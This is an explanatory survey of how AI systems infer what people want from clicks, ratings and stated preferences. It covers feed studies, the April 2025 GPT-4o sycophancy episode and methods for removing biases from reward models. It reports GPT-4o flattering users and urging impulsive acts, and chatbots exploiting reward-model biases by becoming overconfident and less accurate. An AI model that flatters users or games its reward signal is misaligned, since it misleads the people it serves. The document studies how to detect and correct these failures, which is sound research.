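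Facebook's friend suggestions, called People You May Know, showed no detectable bias in either country. In a separate survey of 300 people, users said they thought harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to interact with. The theory predicts this contrast, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and nobody outside Facebook could vary how carefully people chose.

The Facebook and Twitter results also differ on the effect of following stated preferences. Doing so would have reduced favouritism towards users' own race or religion on Facebook, but on Twitter it left users with fewer posts from political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately as well as by reflex.

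### Feeds built from what people say

Researchers have begun to build such feeds rather than only simulate them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, gave 15 people a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of very short videos, and followed them for ten days. One group's extension suggested preferences while they browsed, asked about doubtful cases, and automatically added and removed videos to match their preferences. The comparison group could also state preferences, but had to start the process themselves and rarely did.

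| | Compass | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

In the comparison group, wanted videos made up 20.3% of the feed and took 21.0% of viewing time, so people watched wanted and unwanted videos for about the same length of time. An algorithm that learned only from viewing time would have had almost no way to tell them apart. In the Compass group, people watched wanted videos for roughly one and a half times as long as the others, on average. With 15 people these figures are very rough, and the constant reminders may have changed how the Compass group watched.

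In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged the posts in their news feeds in the order they wanted, and the researchers compared this with the order that would maximise engagement. The two orders overlapped less than would be expected by chance. Random error can't explain this, because if engagement were merely a noisy measure of what people want, the overlap should have been above chance. Unlike the re-ranked Twitter feeds, these feeds kept a similar level of exposure to opposing political views.

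Asking people what they want also has problems, because their first answers can be incomplete. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues had 400 people describe their ideal feed on Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose their own ranking. Half then answered questions from a language model about cases they hadn't considered, such as how much sarcasm a feed of light humour should allow. The other half received similar instructions and revised their descriptions alone. Of those the model questioned, 48% preferred the new feed to the one built from their first description, and 29% preferred the old one. Those who worked alone were split almost evenly. Evidently people's first descriptions left out things that mattered to them, which they did not add when revising alone.

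None of these studies shows what happens when a large platform ranks by users' stated preferences for months. Northwestern University (2026) reported a two-month field experiment covering about 20 million posts, but the experiment compared engagement ranking with date order and with a feed that reduced the influence of extreme users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which seem to show what people want more directly than clicks do. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that used these ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

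OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also gave the model more recent data and changed how the model used memories of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The combined update also did well in standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

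By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong. That night, staff changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account three days later listed more causes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

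The episode is only partial evidence that training on thumbs-up data taught the model to please people at their expense. Neither account reports the result of retraining the model without the thumbs data while keeping everything else the same, which would separate the causes. The company's explanation is plausible, since auditors have found reward models that favour agreement with the user, but it came from the people who ran the system and was made within days.

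The decision to launch is a clearer example of approval misread as benefit, because it involved no complicated mixture of reward signals. People had tried the model and liked it, and OpenAI took this as a reason to think the model was good for them, despite its own testers' doubts. A thumbs-up records one person's reaction to one answer at one moment, so it cannot show whether compliments that are welcome once would do harm as a habit.

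It is still unclear whether the people who clicked thumbs-up made a mistake or wanted the flattery, and audits of reward models don't settle this either. The people who complained in April may not have been the ones who clicked thumbs-up.

### Whether to believe clicks or answers

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. People lose nothing by giving an inaccurate answer, and their answers may fail to predict behaviour or may reflect what they think a researcher wants to hear. Netflix users, for example, tend to put highbrow films on their watch lists and then stream lowbrow shows. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, treat the list as what people think they should watch and the streaming as what they want in the moment. A sceptic could reply that users list films that suit the kind of person they would like to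 be, and stream what they enjoy.

Morewedge and colleagues criticise designers for relying on behaviour, but even they don't want to replace behavioural data with surveys. People often can't explain their choices, like the shoppers with the identical stockings, and behaviour can reveal preferences that nobody has thought to ask about.

The objection is strongest where an honest answer would be embarrassing. Facebook users said they wanted posts from other racial groups as much as posts from their own, but they may have been hiding a preference that showed in their clicks. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked guessed it. They add that participants would have had to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group to hide a bias. That seems too strong, because someone could hide a bias by rating posts from friends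 of another race a little more generously.

They also argue that such politeness should have distorted the ratings of friend suggestions, where they found no bias. But interviewers asked users how much they wanted to see each post, and only how familiar they were with each suggested friend. People have much less reason to misreport whether they know somebody. The Facebook audit therefore can't rule out that the News Feed had picked up a real preference that users would not admit.

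The same doubt applies to X, whose ranking gave less prominence to posts expressing care for others and dependability. Claiming these values makes people look good. If users exaggerated them in the questionnaire, part of the measured gap between their values and their feeds comes from that exaggeration.

Comparing people's clicks with their answers reveals a gap but not its cause. Suppose people watch a gossip video as much as they watch things they value at 7 out of 10, but rate it 4 when asked. The video may be worth 4 to them but hard to resist, which adds 3 points to the value their viewing suggests, or it may be worth 7 and they are embarrassed to say so, which takes 3 points off their answer. Any value in between fits equally well if both effects are present. More data would make the estimates of 7 and 4 more precise, but would not show how much of the gap comes from each effect.

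Other observations help only if someone knows how they relate to the motive. Kleinberg and colleagues propose comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article, reading to the end and writing a comment. Suppose the bias towards a user's own group falls from 3 to 2 to 1 across these behaviours. In fully deliberate choices, the bias might disappear or it might stay at 1. The data don't include such choices, so predicting the bias in them requires a theory of how deliberation works, and psychologists rarely state their theories precisely enough to make that prediction.

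Engineers can sometimes correct for a known influence on behaviour without settling what people really want. Search engines once treated a click as a sign that a result was good, although people click more on results near the top. Researchers measured this effect by tracking people's eyes, and engineers corrected for it. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers, also found that likes and reposts depended heavily on a post's position.

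Experiments can separate some explanations by changing one influence at a time. If people were embarrassed, they should rate the gossip video higher when their answers are anonymous, and if they were acting on impulse, a short pause before each video should reduce viewing. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Afterwards they used it 22% less than before and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. Well-being was also self-reported, but people had less reason to be embarrassed about that answer.

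An experiment of this kind still needs a rule for which choice counts. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they accept that nobody can measure a person's true preferences. Someone might choose a documentary on a Sunday morning and choose gossip after a long day at work, and both choices might reflect what they want. Calling the second choice a lapse would be a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour cannot supply such assumptions.

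## Trials of methods meant to recover the right reasons

Behaviour cannot supply the normative assumptions an observer needs to infer people's reasons, so a method for recovering those reasons has to get the assumptions from somewhere else. Some researchers ask people to explain their choices, and others tell the system which properties to ignore, change what it observes or have it keep several explanations open. In trials, most of these methods reduced some error but often made something else worse.

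### Asking people why

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that must pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison the rater sees, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model can predict all the choices from colour. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger".

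A language model turns the rater's reason into a direction in a space with many dimensions. ReCouPLe trains a second program to turn each recording of the robot into a point in the same space, and splits the recording's score into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder. Training pushes the first part to account for the rater's choice and the remainder to be equal for the two recordings the rater compared.

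Suppose lifting the large red cube scores 3 along the reason's direction and 2 in the remainder, while lifting the small blue cube scores 1 along the reason's direction and 0 in the remainder. An ordinary reward model uses only the totals, 5 and 1, which predict the choice well. ReCouPLe does not penalize the difference of 2 along the reason's direction, but it adds a penalty proportional to the square of the difference in the remainder, which here is 2² = 4. A looser version of the method only encourages the difference along the reason's direction to be larger than the difference in the remainder.

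This procedure doesn't specify what "larger" looks like, so if size and colour always went together, the program could place colour along the reason's direction and still satisfy every requirement. The trials avoided this by reversing the colours between tasks that shared the same reason. The larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up or pull it, and always blue when the robot had to push or place it, so only size fitted the reason in all four tasks.

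Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. The table shows how many comparisons the reward models predicted correctly from images afterwards. Before the swap, every model was right at least 83% of the time.

| Task | Learned from choices in that task | Learned from choices in all four tasks | Learned from choices and reasons in all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 61% | 87% | 100% |
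| Place | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 5% | 59% | 98% |

Much of the improvement came from adding tasks with opposite colours, and the rest came from adding the reasons. The gains were smaller when the system received a numerical description of the scene instead of images, and in the pulling task the reasons lowered accuracy from 91% to 86%. In another test, the background colour predicted the rater's choice. After the colours were swapped, an ordinary reward model was right on 23% of comparisons in one task and 11% in another, while the looser version of ReCouPLe was right on 79% and 90%.

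These tests reverse the misleading cue, which is harder on the model than removing it. If both cubes were grey, a reward model that relied on colour would choose at random, but it would not consistently choose the wrong cube.

Raters would not have to explain every choice. Hwang and colleagues got 78% accuracy on the picking task with numerical descriptions when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, compared with 82% when all of them did and 54% for an ordinary reward model.

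A program wrote all the reasons given to ReCouPLe, using the known reward function, so they were much more reliable than a person's would be. The shoppers who chose among identical stockings, for example, did not know that position had influenced them, and ReCouPLe would have fitted its scores to whatever explanation they gave.

### Separating causes from other information

Yang and colleagues propose CausalRM, a method meant to find the raters' reasons without asking for them. A reward model normally computes its score from a set of numbers. CausalRM compresses these numbers into two shorter lists and computes the score from the first list only. Another component tries to predict the rater's choice from the second list, and training adjusts the lists to make it fail. A further component has to reconstruct the original numbers from both lists, which stops the model from discarding information.

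CausalRM improved average accuracy by about two percentage points over an ordinary reward model on both mathematics and conversation. The gain was slightly larger on datasets unlike the training data, where accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.6% in mathematics and from 59.7% to 62.3% in conversation. CausalRM did slightly worse on three of the 13 test sets, losing the most (1.8 points) on a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Chatbots trained with CausalRM gave the correct final answer to 74.0% of problems like those in the training data, compared with 67.8% for chatbots trained with the ordinary reward model.

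Yang and colleagues also planted a spurious feature in the training data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, chosen and rejected answers were equally likely to have the phrase. The ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, and CausalRM was only 1.7 points less accurate.

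It is not obvious why CausalRM did so well. The phrase appeared only in the chosen answer in 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of training pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 4%. A scorer that picked the answer with the phrase and guessed on the other 32% of pairs would be right 80% of the time, more often than CausalRM was on clean conversations. A method that keeps whatever predicts choices should therefore keep the phrase. If anything, removing predictive information from the second list should push the phrase into the first.

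A rival method that compresses the numbers without splitting them lost 4.0 points in the same test, so compression may provide much of the protection. This result does not show whether compression would also remove a spurious feature that is harder to compress, such as a confident tone.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Developers can also correct a reward model after training, if they can name the properties it should ignore. Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, covers five properties: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples, they found the reward model's internal units (its *neurons*) whose activity rose or fell most closely with each property. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM fixes those neurons at their median values, so they no longer respond to the answer.

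SteerRM, from Sun and colleagues, edits features instead of single neurons. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal numbers down into many features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Sun and colleagues compared 500 pairs of answers that had the same words but differed in whether they used Markdown formatting. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, including one that responded to the asterisks that mark bold text. SteerRM sets these ten features to zero during scoring.

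Both groups used RM-Bench, whose correct answers have the richer style in the easy comparisons and the plainer style in the hard ones. A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on both. The table therefore includes the gap between easy and hard scores, along with results for some simpler corrections.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
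| Skywork (2024) | None | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 41.6 |
| Skywork (2024) | SteerRM | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% | 27.4 |
| Skywork (2024) | Subtract the average effect of formatting | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% | −60.7 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 38.6 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 39.9 |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty for length | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 22.8 |
| FsfairX | Subtract a fitted length curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −20.4 |

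SteerRM closed about a third of the gap for the Skywork model. Across six reward models, it raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points and lowered it on the easy ones by 5.1. The loss on easy comparisons is not necessarily harmful, since the reward models had been getting some of them right only because of the formatting. Accuracy on the normal comparisons, where the styles match, is a better test of damage, and it fell by 1.0 point on average.

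Cruder edits did much more damage. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers reversed the Skywork model's bias and left its accuracy on normal comparisons close to chance. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between formatting and quality in the model's internal representations. Using the features found in Skywork to correct another model, Tulu, raised Tulu's accuracy on hard comparisons from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered it on normal ones from 73.8% to 63.4%.

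CIRM avoided a trade-off for the reward model FsfairX largely because it changed very little. It fixed fewer than 0.1% of the model's neurons, and the model's bias towards longer answers hardly changed. For a second reward model, CIRM fixed 1.7% of the neurons, which raised accuracy on the hard comparisons from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered it by half a point on the easy ones. Shinoda and colleagues then used this model to train a chatbot. A judge model chose the chatbot's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's 50% of the time with CIRM, 47% with no correction and 40% with a fixed penalty for length.

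Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, choose different corrections for different datasets. They start from a list of properties, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and the use of emoji. For each property, they find a direction C in the reward model's internal numbers that varies with it. A reward model computes its score by multiplying those numbers by a list of weights, w, and BiasReducer changes the weights to

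w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

With λ = 1, the weights no longer respond to differences along C, and with λ = 0.5, the response is half as strong. Liu and colleagues set λ separately for each property, subject to a limit on how much accuracy the reward model may lose on ordinary preference data. For a new dataset, the system ranks the properties by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each correction would change the scores, then applies the corrections for the highest-ranked properties.

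Liu and colleagues' correction raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of real human choices that conflicted with style. Gains on hard comparisons alone could come from reversing a bias, as the subtraction in the table did, but Liu and colleagues also trained chatbots with the corrected scores. Compared with training on uncorrected scores, this reduced one chatbot's average answer length from 331 words to 285 and raised its quality rating from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. Another chatbot became less verbose and less sycophantic, while its quality stayed the same.

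BiasReducer does not require data on which answers people preferred in the new dataset. This makes it easy to use, but the method therefore cannot take into account whether those people wanted the property. On a dataset of recipe requests, for example, it could make the reward model less sensitive to length even though people had a good reason to prefer longer answers.

### When one bias replaces another

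Removing one bias from a reward model can strengthen the effect of another when developers use the model to train a chatbot. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama chatbot using Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that heavily penalised hedging in Fein and colleagues' audit. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran each version four times.

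| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the chatbot more confident and less factually accurate. Its score on a standard multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the harm. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the change.

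Training shifts a chatbot towards whatever raises its score. Under the strongest penalty, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points, on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for sounding unsure. The chatbot can therefore easily gain points by dropping the hedge, whether or not it knows the answer.

This explains the 0.04 rise in confidence better than the 0.15 fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the chatbot less room to work out a fact. If so, part of the damage came from too strong a penalty, not from a shift to another bias.

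Other results suggest that such shifts can happen but are not inevitable. In Shinoda and colleagues' trial, penalising length in one reward model raised a chatbot's average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66, but penalising it in another had no such effect. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour sycophancy. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in their training runs.

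Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out substitution. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test answers but start training from different chatbots. Any measure computed from the test answers is the same in all four, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. Yet after training, one chatbot improves cleanly, another improves while a second bias grows, a third swaps one bias for another without improving, and the last gets worse from overcorrection. The test cannot distinguish them because training leads each chatbot towards answers that differ from those in the test.

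The fitted length curve in the RM-Bench table shows how misleading a fixed test can be. When answers to different prompts were pooled, the curve cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models gave longer answers lower scores after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

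Developers can test for substitution by training chatbots with and without the correction, then comparing their accuracy and several other properties. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least response length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting chatbot. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. Their recommended test can still miss biases in properties that developers don't measure.

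### Choosing better observations

Amin and Singh showed that an observer can tell some reward functions apart by changing the environment. Closing the commuter's footpath, for example, would show whether she enjoys setting out for the station or only wants to get to work.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a system chooses the environment for each demonstration. It starts by cycling through the available environments. Then it estimates how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour in each environment depends on the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain, and requests the next demonstration where this dependence is strongest.

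The researchers tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals. With only 20 demonstrations, the system did as well as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal and wandered evenly through the open squares, which showed that the demonstrator valued those squares equally.

The version that needed only 20 demonstrations chose its environments from the start. Another version went through the mazes in turn for the first third of its 100 demonstrations, and caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The mathematical guarantee applies only if this initial phase is long enough to make the system's estimates reliable, which could take much longer. In other tests, choosing environments helped most when a few of them were very different from the rest. In that case, the largest regret across 1,000 new environments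 was 0.13 for the version without the initial phase and 0.20 for the version that only cycled through them. When the training environments all differed from each other by about the same amount, the figures were 0.029 and 0.032. When they were equivalent, choosing made no difference.

With enough demonstrations, the method can remove any ambiguity that at least one of the available environments would resolve, including ambiguity from potential shaping. Any other ambiguity remains, no matter how many demonstrations the system observes. For example, an observer who can close footpaths but never offers the commuter a taxi learns nothing about how much she would like one.

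The method also assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. The researchers prove that departures from this assumption add an error proportional to how suboptimal the behaviour is.

### Keeping several explanations

A system can also keep several reward functions when the evidence fits more than one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be learned from several people who all act imperfectly. The designer states a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and the system keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit.

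Suppose two colleagues with the same tastes use a machine that sells tea, coffee and cocoa. One always takes tea and the other always takes coffee. Each drink has a reward of at least 0, the three rewards add up to 1, and the designer believes that neither person's choice is more than 0.2 worse than the best drink. Many reward functions satisfy these conditions, including one that assigns 0.6 to tea, 0.4 to coffee and 0 to cocoa, and another that assigns the same reward to all three.

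An assistant can act cautiously without deciding which of them is right by working out its largest possible regret for each drink, which is 0.2 for tea, 0.2 for coffee and 0.6 for cocoa. It can safely serve tea if a loss of 0.2 is acceptable, and should ask otherwise. When the set is very wide, every action may carry a large possible regret, and asking or doing nothing may be the only safe choice.

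This protection depends on the limits being right. Suppose cocoa is really worth 0.8 and the other drinks 0.1 each, but neither colleague has noticed the cocoa button. Their choices are 0.7 worse than the best one, so the true reward function is not in the set, and the assistant's regret for serving tea is 0.7 instead of the guaranteed maximum of 0.2. The method also assumes that all the demonstrators want the same thing. If the colleagues have different tastes, it will treat the difference as imperfection.

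Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and that a varied group can narrow it to nearly the right answer even if nobody acts optimally. They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, a measure of error in the inferred reward function fell from 0.39 to 0.04. A standard method that fits a single model to all the behaviour improved only from 0.56 to 0.55, because most demonstrators walked past most portals.

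For these tests, Kim and colleagues kept only one reward function from the set, the one that most favoured the demonstrators over a deliberately poor policy. This gives a robot or chatbot a single goal to pursue, but it discards the information about uncertainty that a cautious assistant would need. They also acknowledge that designers often won't know the limits, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance.

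### Helping people reflect first

In 2025 the economists Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan, Sophia Pink and Ashesh Rambachan proposed using algorithms to help people reflect on their choices. A system could then learn from the choices people make after reflection instead of their first reactions. Under this approach, the smart pantry would show the owner how quickly the Doritos disappear and ask what size of bag to order. It would give the answer more weight than an empty bag as evidence of what the owner wants.

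The main objection is that the system influences the answer it gets. A pantry that shows its owner a month's calories will probably get a different reply from one that shows photographs of parties. Both displays could be accurate, and the owner might endorse either reply. If the system then concludes that the owner wants small bags, it may have learned the effect of its own display.

Earlier evidence supports both the proposal and the objection. Questions from a language model helped some Bluesky users describe a feed they liked better, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training changed how people judged. Randomly assigning people to helpers that present the facts differently would show how much the answers depend on the helper. If the answers agreed across helpers, the helper's presentation would be less likely to explain them.

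### What each method assumes about people

Asking for reasons, choosing environments and prompting reflection all collect new evidence from the people concerned. The corrections to reward models rely mostly on a designer's judgement about which properties people do not want, and CausalRM relies on patterns in choices people have already made. In each case, the system can still misattribute a motive if the method's assumption about people is wrong.

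| Method | What it assumes about people | What happens if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ReCouPLe | They know why they chose and say so | The system learns a plausible but false reason |
| CausalRM | The information that best predicts their choices is what they cared about | A spurious feature that predicts choices well can survive |
| CIRM and SteerRM | They do not want the properties the designer named | Useful detail or formatting loses credit |
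| BiasReducer | They do not want the listed properties that most affect the scores | It removes a preference that people in that dataset really have |
| Active IRL | They act optimally apart from a known amount of randomness | False beliefs and habits still look like wants |
| Keeping a set of reward functions | They share the same wants and fall short by no more than a stated amount | The true reward function may not be in the set |
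| Reflection | Their considered choices are closer to what they want | The system learns the helper's influence as a wish |
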